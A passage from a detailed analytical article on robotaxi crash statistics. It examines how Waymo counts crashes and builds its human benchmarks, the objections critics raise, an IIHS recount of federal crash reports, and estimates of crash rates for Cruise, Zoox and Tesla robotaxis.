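Some of the high injury-crash rate among San Francisco's human drivers must be real, since the city is dense and has many pedestrians and cyclists, but some may come from how people and police report minor injuries. San Francisco's benchmark has 3.5 injury crashes for every airbag crash, compared with 1.5 in Phoenix. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between localities and that it applies a single national correction everywhere. Whether an airbag deploys doesn't depend on anyone reporting a minor injury, which may be why the reductions in airbag crashes vary less, from 77% to 92%.

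### Which crashes count against Waymo

Waymo counts injury crashes for its hub using its own reports to NHTSA. A crash counts if its report includes any alleged injury, from minor to fatal. Crashes of "unknown" severity also count if the written narrative mentions an injury. The first version of the hub left out these "unknown" crashes. Waymo changed the rule in October 2024 after hearing from two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). A review of the older reports added four crashes.

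The same review added a crash in which a minibike rider fell off and the riderless minibike tumbled into a Waymo's lane. The collision with the Waymo hadn't hurt the rider, so the federal report listed no injuries. Waymo now counts it as an injury crash, because databases of human drivers' crashes would include an injury from any point in the crash sequence.

For the broader airbag measure, Waymo uses the airbag field in the federal report and then checks its video for deployed airbags in other vehicles. When a federal report alleges a serious or fatal injury, Waymo requests the police report, because the human benchmark relies on injury grades assigned by police. It counts the crash if an officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If the police report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the outcome as unknown.

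This procedure could miss some crashes. If an injury was alleged to be moderate in the federal report but police graded it as incapacitating, Waymo wouldn't make a request under the rule it describes. The count is so small that three more crashes would double Waymo's total and lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. A measure limited to its own passengers would leave out most of the people a robotaxi could hurt. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault, which it regards as a legal determination. This makes the comparison fairer, because the human benchmark includes vehicles whose drivers did nothing wrong. Comparing only the crashes Waymo caused with every crash involving human drivers would make Waymo look much safer than it is.

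Waymo excludes two kinds of crash from its rate that it must report to NHTSA: those in which nothing touched the Waymo but someone alleges that it contributed, and those in which a Waymo was hit while parked in a valid space. Police data don't count vehicles that made no contact as involved in a crash, and they treat parked vehicles as fixed objects, so including these crashes only for Waymo would inflate its rate. Crashes in which a Waymo is hit while stopped in a traffic lane still count.

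The rule about contact is consistent, but it leaves out vehicles that cause a crash without touching another car. If a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and the two cars behind it collide with each other, neither side of the comparison would record the robotaxi. These rates therefore won't show whether robotaxis cause such crashes more often than human drivers do.

The June 2025 change in federal reporting rules creates another small uncertainty. Waymo expects no effect on its injury count because it considers all injury crashes still reportable. But the amended order exempts some minor collisions that leave a passenger slightly hurt. If Waymo stopped reporting these, its reported injury rate would fall slightly even if its driving stayed the same.

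Waymo has also dropped its comparison for crashes with any amount of property damage, because no human benchmark follows the new federal thresholds. Many of these crashes are very slight. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

In June 2025 Waymo removed police-reported crashes from the hub too, because California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property. That explanation is reasonable, but the change also removed a less flattering figure from the hub. In the study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, the reduction was 80% for injury crashes and 55% for police-reported ones. Waymo kept the police-reported results in its downloadable files.

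### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark comes from Scanlon and colleagues (2024), a team led by Waymo researchers. They took police-reported crashes from state databases and divided the number of passenger vehicles involved by the miles passenger vehicles drive. They included only the counties where Waymo operates and the kinds of road it mainly uses. Waymo later built a benchmark for Austin in a similar way.

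Robotaxis need to be compared with local drivers because human crash rates differ so much between places. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Using a national average would overstate how well a robotaxi fleet compares with local drivers in Boston and understate it in Memphis.

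Waymo says it leaves freeways out of the benchmark because it has driven only limited miles on them. It doesn't state whether the 271.3 million miles it uses to calculate its own rates also exclude freeway driving. If they include it, Waymo's rate looks a little too low, because freeways tend to have fewer crashes per mile. The effect is probably small. Even if a tenth of the miles were on freeways and produced no injury crashes, Waymo's rate on surface streets would be 0.75 per million miles, and the reduction would be 80% instead of 82%.

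#### Reweighting by location

Robotaxis go where passengers want to travel, which tends to be the dense parts of a city, where human drivers crash more often. Chen and colleagues (2024), also at Waymo, developed a way to adjust for this. They divide each city into cells of about half a square mile, calculate the human crash rate in each one, and average those rates in proportion to Waymo's miles:

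adjusted benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell).

Take an invented city with only two zones.

| | Downtown | Suburbs | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human miles | 100 million | 900 million | 1,000 million |
| Human-driven vehicles in injury crashes | 600 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Human rate per million miles | 6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Share of Waymo's miles | 60% | 40% | 100% |

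The ordinary city benchmark is 2.4. Weighting the human drivers' rates by where Waymo drives gives an adjusted benchmark of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. If Waymo's rate were 1.1, it would be 54% below the ordinary benchmark and 75% below the adjusted one. The second comparison is fairer because the ordinary benchmark includes all the easy suburban miles that Waymo doesn't drive.

The adjustment Waymo introduced in October 2024 raised the injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, and the airbag benchmark by 18%. Waymo publishes the miles and crash counts for every cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

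The matching is still fairly coarse. Quartz (2026) overstates its precision by describing the human drivers in the comparison as "traveling identical routes". A half-square-mile cell can contain both a quiet side street and a dangerous junction, and the data don't show how Waymo and human drivers divide their miles between the two.

### How much the adjustments matter

After the reweighting, Waymo applies the 32% underreporting adjustment to the injury benchmark. Both adjustments raise the benchmark, which makes Waymo look better. The table below removes them from the latest injury figures, using the 29% reweighting effect from 2024. That effect has probably changed as Waymo has expanded, so the last two rows are approximate.

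| Injury benchmark | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the underreporting adjustment | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without the location reweighting | About 2.9 | 77% |
| Without either | About 2.0 | 66% |

The 74% figure is cautious because it assumes that human drivers reported every injury crash to the police. The reweighting is also well justified, so there is little reason to prefer the 66% figure. Even if both adjustments were wrong, Waymo's injury rate would be about a third of the human rate.

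Results for individual cities are more sensitive to the underreporting adjustment. Los Angeles already has the smallest published reduction, and removing the adjustment lowers it from 65% to 49%.

The airbag comparison is a useful check because Waymo does not adjust it for underreporting. The published reduction is 82%, or about 78% without the reweighting.

### Which kinds of crash fell most

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed study behind the hub and covers 56.7 million rider-only miles. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports, built human benchmarks from state crash and mileage data, and sorted both sets of crashes into 11 types.

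Vehicle-to-vehicle crashes at intersections had the largest reduction. Injury crashes of this type were 96% below the benchmark (95% interval, 87% to 99%), and intersection crashes with an airbag deployment were 91% below it (76% to 98%). Single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly below the benchmark.

To calculate intervals like these, the researchers compare two Poisson counts. If Waymo has x crashes in m miles and human drivers have y crashes in M miles, they treat the total, x + y, as fixed. Waymo's share of that total then follows a binomial distribution with probability

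p = Rm ÷ (Rm + M),

where R is Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate. They find the range of p that is compatible with the observed share and solve for R.

Waymo has since extended the breakdown to 271.3 million miles. These are the main types of injury crash:

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
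| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Lateral, such as a sideswipe | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for almost half of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Among injury crashes, the reduction is weakest for front-to-rear crashes, at 48%. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, the reduction is 41% for front-to-rear crashes and smaller for head-on crashes (about 31%) and secondary crashes (about 37%), though neither of the smaller reductions is statistically significant. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but about 17% of the benchmark's. Their share is larger because other types of injury crash fell by more, and Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is still about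 half the human rate.

Waymo's 48% reduction in front-to-rear crashes could mean that its cars rarely run into other vehicles but are hit from behind about as often as any other car. A typical front-to-rear crash involves one vehicle that hits and one that gets hit, and the benchmark counts both. A car that never ran into anyone but was hit from behind at the average rate would therefore be in half as many of these crashes as average.

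The airbag figures fit this explanation. In crashes where any vehicle's airbag deploys, a human-driven car's own airbag deploys about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one-sixth for a Waymo. This suggests that the other vehicle in a Waymo crash often takes the more violent frontal impact. Neither pattern proves that Waymos rarely hit the car ahead. The totals by crash type also can't rule out abrupt braking, which could provoke extra collisions from behind even in a fleet that avoided almost all other crashes.

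### Objections to the comparison

The transport writer David Zipper argued in January 2026 that whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers is still unsettled. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. In the cities it serves, however, injury rates differ more than fivefold, so doubts about that result require a flaw in the comparison large enough to explain the difference. Critics have proposed several possible flaws.

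#### Waymo does its own research

Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies, chose the outcomes and built the benchmarks. The company points out that the main papers were peer reviewed and that anyone can download the data. Each crash entry includes its federal report number, so a sceptic can check whether Waymo classified the crash correctly. Lee and Hesse's work shows that such checks can change the count.

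Peer review and revision have also changed the results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2023), which covered 7.1 million miles, reported an 85% reduction in injury crashes in an early version and 80% in the published version.

Waymo says its methods follow the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. Under the checklist, researchers should define crashes the same way for both groups, match driving conditions as closely as the data allow, and report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. These requirements are sensible, and the checklist's developers are turning it into an international standard. But its lead author, Scanlon, also led the work on Waymo's benchmarks, and Kusano and colleagues assessed their own compliance. Using the checklist makes it easier to see what a study did but doesn't replace an outside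 audit.

Outsiders can check the crashes more easily than the mileage, which comes from Waymo. A modest error in the mileage wouldn't change the conclusion. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the injury reduction would be 80% instead of 82%. IIHS has counted the crashes itself and also found a lower rate than for human drivers.

#### Some of the cars are empty

A Waymo has no driver who could be injured, and between trips it may be empty. This probably lowers its injury rate even if it crashes as often as a human-driven car. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the vehicle and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag point is stronger because the 82% reduction in airbag crashes matches the reduction in injury crashes, so empty seats are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

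Empty miles also affect the comparison because Waymo's mileage includes them even though they carry no one. If 40% of a robotaxi fleet's miles were empty (an invented figure), a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.12 per million miles with a passenger aboard, which is 70% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. Human taxi and ride-hailing drivers also travel between passengers, but people driving themselves generally don't.

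Cheap robotaxi rides could lead to more driving, and the effect on crashes would depend on what the robotaxi trips replace. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but this is the wrong threshold because it doesn't account for that difference. At Waymo's current rate, a robotaxi would have to drive about 5.6 miles to produce as many injury crashes as a human driver does in one. Replacing a car journey with a robotaxi journey would therefore almost always reduce crashes, but replacing a train journey, or adding a journey that nobody would otherwise have made, could increase them.

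#### Average drivers are a low bar

Waymo defends its use of average drivers, including drunk and tired ones, by noting that researchers assessed earlier safety technologies in the same way.

Suppose that a third of human injury crashes happened only because the driver was impaired, and that impaired driving made up a negligible share of miles. A stricter benchmark that excluded those crashes would be 2.51 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 73% instead of 82%. Sober drivers would match Waymo's rate only if impairment caused most human injury crashes.

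Waymo also uses simulations to compare its system with an ideal driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, Waymo's system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately Waymo modelled the crashes and the behaviour of everyone involved.

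Professional ride-hailing drivers would be another demanding comparison, but Waymo says that no public source has their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made a narrower comparison in San Francisco, using Uber data from California's utilities regulator. Waymo's total crash rate was close to that of Uber's human drivers. The comparison covered only about a million of Waymo's driverless miles and counted crashes of any severity, for which reporting differs most between robotaxis and people. It is therefore weak evidence about injuries, but it suggests that results can depend heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison.

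The benchmark also includes old cars, while Waymo's fleet is fairly new and has modern safety equipment. The best evidence on how much this matters is an insurance-claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Limiting the human benchmark to cars from model years 2018 to 2021 reduced Waymo's advantage by only about two percentage points.

#### Robotaxis drive at different hours

After its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) listed hours of operation among the conditions a fair comparison should account for. The hub still doesn't adjust for them, because its human mileage data are annual averages. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues made this adjustment for 127 million miles through September 2025 in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They combined official crash and mileage records with detailed traffic data from the company Inrix to calculate human crash rates by place, hour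 and day.

Human drivers crashed most often between midnight and 4 a.m. Depending on the outcome and city, their rate in those hours was 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. The overnight share of Waymo's driving is about four times the average human driver's, so comparing crash rates without accounting for the time of day makes Waymo look worse.

After matching for location, hour and day, Scanlon and colleagues found these reductions:

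| Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 86% | 80% to 93% |
| Serious injury or worse | 90% | 78% to 100% |

With the adjustment, Waymo estimates that it was in 359 fewer injury crashes over those 127 million miles than human drivers would have been, and that 189 of them, or 53%, would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Drunk and tired driving is most common at night, so a robotaxi that replaces a late-night drive probably prevents more harm per mile than one that replaces a weekday commute. But Waymo's injury rate was significantly lower than that of human drivers in every period the researchers examined, so night driving doesn't explain the whole reduction.

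#### Old and new software together

The hub combines every driverless mile since 2020, so years of good results could obscure the effect of a dangerous new software release. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown quickly.

Successive editions of the hub allow a rough test of whether Waymo's newer miles are as safe as its earlier ones. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 83% fewer airbag crashes. Both figures were 82% at 220 million miles, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and they are still 82% at 271 million. If the 101 million miles after that first edition had brought only a 41% reduction in injury crashes, the overall reduction would have dropped to about 67%. The newer miles must therefore have been roughly as safe as the earlier ones, unless changes in the benchmark or the mix of cities concealed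 a decline. This test would not detect a problem that lasted only a few weeks or affected only one city.

#### Help from remote workers

Some critics question whether cars that can ask remote workers for help are really autonomous. Waymo cites an independent audit which concluded that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The crash rate describes the service as it operates, including that help, so the objection doesn't undermine it. But the rate can't show how safely the cars would drive if they lost contact with the remote workers, or if the fleet grew faster than the number of workers available to help.

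#### Other cities and weather

The results may not carry over to places unlike those Waymo serves now. Analysts cited by Quartz note that its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so neither Waymo's rate nor the human benchmark includes much driving in snow.

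## Independent recounts and the smaller robotaxi fleets

The main outside check on Waymo's safety figures is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), which recounted the federal crash reports for IIHS. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of them per mile than human drivers.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

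The researchers started with the reports that robotaxi companies filed from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They read the narratives and dropped 239 incidents that weren't public-road crashes with the automation on, such as a parking gate's arm hitting the car. They kept crashes in which a supervisor took control at the last moment to try to avoid the collision. They also dropped two reports that had too little text to judge, which left 736 incidents.

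For each crash, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on it. They always answered yes if an airbag deployed, and usually no if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 of the 736 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, for a total of 159 (22%). Waymo's vehicles were in 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of them with no human driver in the car.

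Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so 64 crashes is 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was therefore about 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Fourteen of Waymo's crashes injured someone, or 0.28 per million miles against 1.49 for human drivers, which is 81% lower. It is unclear from the reports whether anyone was hurt in another seven. Counting all seven as injury crashes would lower the reduction to 72%.

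The researchers read the narratives, so they could also tell which car hit which. In two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, a Waymo ran into the car ahead twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers do. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, though chance could explain that difference. There is no sign here that Waymo's braking causes an unusual number of collisions from behind. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, 19% above the human rate, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

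The study also bears on the objection that empty robotaxis have nobody aboard to hurt. Of the 64 Waymos, 31 were empty, and 81% of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone in the Waymo. If the empty cars' crashes had involved a known or possible injury as often as the others did, the reduction in such crashes would be about 66%, instead of the 75% the same data give without this correction. Empty seats therefore account for some, but not most, of Waymo's advantage in injuries.

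### What two crashes can show about Austin

The results differ widely between cities. The overall interval below comes from the paper. The city intervals are exact Poisson intervals, with the human rate treated as known.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
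| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |

Austin's figure rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. At the local human rate, one would expect 1.93 crashes over that distance, so two is the closest possible count to parity. (The paper gives the difference as 3% because it divides rounded rates.) One crash fewer would have put Waymo 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. Two crashes are too few to support the contrast in Carscoops' headline, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Waymo's later figure for Austin, 84% fewer injury crashes, covers 38 times as many miles.

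In San Francisco, the reduction is only 35%, and 25 crashes is enough to take that result seriously. Geography probably explains much of it. Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco County, but the human rate covers the whole urbanised area, including Oakland. Human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in that wider area, while Waymo's own benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. The underreporting adjustment explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining 3.6-fold gap is presumably because Waymo's benchmark covers drivers in the dense streets where it operates, rather than across the region.

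The mileage estimates for human drivers are also uncertain. The official estimate for the San Francisco area rose 29% between 2023 and 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may reflect an error or a change in state reporting. With the 2023 human rate, Waymo's reduction there would be 43%.

The overall 68% figure is more robust. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human driving in the comparison but only a tenth of Waymo's miles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there still gives 67%.

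### A stricter or looser rule

The coding rule relies on three researchers to judge correctly, from a company's own description of a crash, whether an ordinary driver would have reported it. The descriptions are often vague, and nearly all contain redactions. If real drivers report less than the researchers imagined, the study counts too many Waymo crashes and the true reduction is larger, or smaller if drivers report more.

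| Waymo driverless crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe", as published | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those plus a tenth of the "no" group | About 95 | 1.90 | 53% lower |
| Every reported crash | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row mixes levels of severity, so it is not a fair comparison, but it shows how much the result depends on the rule. Waymo would be level with human drivers only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of 308 crashes, or 45%.

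They tested their judgement by looking for signs of police involvement in the federal reports. They found them in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes, and took this as evidence that their count was, if anything, too high. The percentages rise in the right order, but the "no" group is so large that 16% of it outweighs the shortfall in the other two. Applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the percentages give about 83 with police involvement, not 64, which lowers the estimated reduction from 68% to 59%. Police may well be more likely to come when a car has no driver, so 59% is probably too low, but the check doesn't show that the 68% reduction is conservative.

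Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) counted 88 crashes in police records over four years. If that period ended around mid-2026, by which time Waymo had driven 92.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the rate is roughly one crash per million miles, close to the 1.10 that the researchers reached by reading narratives. The other driver fled in 43 of the 88 crashes. Experts suggested confusion and sudden braking as possible causes of the crashes. Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to hit-and-runs.

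### Why the injury results agree

The reductions in injury crashes from the two analyses are almost identical, but the rates behind them are not.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's hub |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Waymo injury crashes counted | Those a person would report to the police | Any alleged injury |
| Human drivers compared | Whole urbanised areas | Waymo's counties, weighted by where it drives |
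| Underreporting adjustment | None | 32% of injury crashes |
| Waymo rate per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human rate per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

Waymo's injury rates for both its own cars and human drivers are about two and a half times as high as those in the independent recount, largely because the company includes slight injuries and raises the human benchmark to match. It is reassuring that two such different ways of matching the groups give similar results, although their agreement to within one percentage point is partly luck.

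The results for crashes of every severity are further apart. Waymo's study of its first 7.1 million driverless miles found 55% fewer police-reported crashes, compared with 68% fewer in the recount. Part of that gap could be chance or a change in Waymo's driving, since the earlier study covered far fewer miles. But the choice of counting rule also matters most for minor crashes, because whether a dented bumper counts depends on who judges it and who reports it, while injuries are less ambiguous.

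The recount's analysis is independent of Waymo's, but it uses Waymo's mileage figures and Waymo's narratives of its own crashes. An undetected fault in Waymo's reporting would therefore affect both studies. Teoh and Kidd also helped write the RAVE checklist with Waymo researchers.

Press criticism has focused on how hard the data are to interpret. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, wrote that crash data on human drivers are easy to get but the robotaxi data are difficult to sort through. The researchers largely agree, and say their own method is unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

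The two groups also crashed on different roads, which weakens the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24%). Waymo had no crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph, where human drivers had 20% of theirs. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit for either group, so the study can't separate the effect of better driving from the effect of slower streets.

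City rankings also change with the benchmark. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) describes a study in which Phoenix had the widest gap between robotaxis and human drivers. The IIHS figures also show Phoenix with the lowest robotaxi crash rate and the widest gap. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, Austin has the lowest robotaxi rate and San Francisco has the widest gap.

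In New York, by contrast, Hunter College and the street-advocacy group Open Plans found Waymo's cars more dangerous than the city's human-driven cabs, according to KFYI's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (2026). KFYI links this result to Waymo's low mileage in the city, so it may have the same problem as the Austin result.

### Cruise and Zoox

The recount includes crashes from other fleets, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for them because they lacked the fleets' mileage. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that the researchers thought a person might have reported, nearly all of them in 2023. Cruise stopped driverless operation that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

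Cruise had 32 of those crashes in San Francisco. It would have needed to drive about 12 million driverless miles there for its crash rate to match that of the area's human drivers in 2023. The researchers had no mileage figure to check whether it did.

They judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to count, compared with 18% of Waymo's. These percentages can't be used as crash rates because they depend on the number of minor crashes as well as serious ones. A fleet with fewer trivial scrapes would have a higher percentage even if it had no more serious crashes per mile.

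Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 crashes in the sample, ten of which met the standard. The researchers classed none of those ten as driverless, so they don't show how Zoox's cars perform without a supervisor.

### Do Tesla's robotaxis crash four to eight times as often as people?

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. Tesla had reported 14 crashes by mid-January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) confirms that total. Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles, and compared that rate with two figures for human drivers.

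| Figure | What counts as a crash | Miles per crash | Tesla's robotaxis by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis | Anything reportable to NHTSA, including backing into a pole at 1 mph | 57,000 | |
| Average US driver, from Tesla | A "minor collision", Tesla's own category | 229,000 | 4 times as often |
| Average US driver, police-reported | A crash on which the police file a report | 500,000 | Almost 9 times as often, published as 8 |

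Gioino (2026) repeated the claim in the Fortune article *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*. The arithmetic is right, but each row counts something different.

The Tesla was stationary in four of the 14 crashes and moving at less than 5 mph in another four. Two crashes injured someone. Many of the others would probably not have been reported to police if a person had been driving. The 500,000-mile figure also counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved. In the national totals for 2022, a vehicle was in a police-reported crash about every 304,000 miles, which lowers the "eight times" to about five before any adjustment for severity.

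The IIHS results can be used to correct roughly for severity. Teoh and colleagues judged 14% of crashes reportable when the automated car was stopped, about a quarter when it was moving at up to 10 mph, and 43% between 11 and 44 mph. Applying those shares to the speeds of Tesla's 14 crashes gives between three and four comparable crashes, or 4.5 per million miles, compared with 3.48 for human drivers in Austin. The estimate for Tesla is probably too low, because the shares come from years when companies had to report more of the trivial contacts. If twice as many of Tesla's crashes were comparable, its rate would be about 2.6 times the human rate.

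The mileage is also a guess. In January, Electrek read a chart in Tesla's earnings report as showing about 500,000 miles by November 2025. In February, it put the total through November at about 700,000, then extrapolated to 800,000. It described these as paid miles. If the cars also drove without paying passengers, the total distance was longer and the crash rate lower. If 40% of all miles were unpaid, for example, "four times" would become 2.4 times.

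Chance also makes the rate uncertain. The 95% interval for a count of 14 is 7.7 to 23.5, so even if the mileage is exactly right, the true rate could be anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. The whole range is well above both human figures, so chance doesn't explain the gap, though mismatched definitions could explain most of it.

EV Powered's *automated tesla robotaxi crashing 4 x more than human driven cars* gives Waymo one accident every 98,000 miles. By the reasoning applied to Tesla, Waymo would appear to crash between two and five times as often as people, although its rate of comparable crashes is about a third of the human rate.

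None of this shows that Tesla's robotaxis are safe. Their monitors could intervene at any moment, and Electrek reasonably argues that they probably prevented some crashes. The 14 crashes therefore reflect the combined performance of the software and a trained human, as a Level 2 crash rate does.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo in the same city avoids some of the problems with human benchmarks. Waymo had 51 reported crashes in Austin by February 2026, and Gioino gives its mileage there as 6.34 million through September 2025. That is at most about 8 crashes per million miles, against Tesla's 17.5. The uncertainty interval for the ratio of Tesla's rate to Waymo's runs from about 1.2 to 3.9. The comparison isn't exact because the reporting rules changed partway through Waymo's record, but it is better evidence against Tesla than the fourfold or eightfold claim.

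### Tesla's driverless record by late 2026

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July it claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The federal data has no "notable" category, and by then it included several driverless crashes.

By the end of September, Motorhead had counted 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal reports, 19 in cars with monitors and 24 in cars without, and put the driverless distance at nearly 2 million miles. That gives about 12 driverless crashes per million miles, with an interval of roughly 8 to 18. This rate is lower than the estimated 17.5 for the monitored cars, but the intervals overlap and both mileages are approximate.

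Tesla's driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. The two public mileage figures suggest that mileage grew faster than crashes, although Motorhead argues the reverse. Tesla had six to nine driverless crashes in its first 380,000 miles, depending on the date to which that total runs, or at least 16 per million. Over the next 1.6 million miles or so it had 15 to 18, or about 11 per million at most. Electrek counted about 42 active cars in Austin in February, and NHTSA's *ODI RESUME* (2026), opened in October, estimates 1,000 vehicles. With that growth, monthly crashes would probably jump even if each car had become safer.

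Injury crashes are easier to compare than minor ones, though there are very few of them. Motorhead lists two with monitors aboard and one without. The one without a monitor, in nearly 2 million miles, gives a rate of about 0.5 per million miles, with an interval from almost zero to 2.8. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 per million miles, or six or seven injury crashes over the same distance. On this measure Tesla's driverless cars look better than human drivers, the reverse of the February claim. However, the benchmark reflects the parts of Austin where Waymo drives, and Tesla now operates in other cities too. Two or three late reports of injuries would also erase most of the apparent advantage. In an earlier case, Tesla first filed a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then revised the report five months later to show that someone had gone to hospital.

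The label on an injury report can also make an event sound more violent than it was. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph in September 2026. One of its two riders later alleged that they had sought medical care, and the federal report classes the event as a minor injury with hospitalisation.

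Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, had eight reported crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars, all in Austin, and four involved cars with a human supervisor. The crashes range from a 0.4 mph contact with an SUV to a 53 mph collision in Florida for which injuries are listed as "unknown". Without separate mileage for the Cybercab, its crash rate can't be calculated.

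Motorhead found five Tesla crashes that happened while a remote worker was steering, three of them since the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged in all five. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox contain no such case. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but the database covers only crashes, so it leaves out every takeover that went well. Removing the three recent cases would lower Tesla's driverless rate from about 12 to 10.5 per million miles. From a passenger's point of view, they belong in the count because the service relied on the remote driver to complete the trip.

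## Driver-assist crash rates from vehicle telemetry

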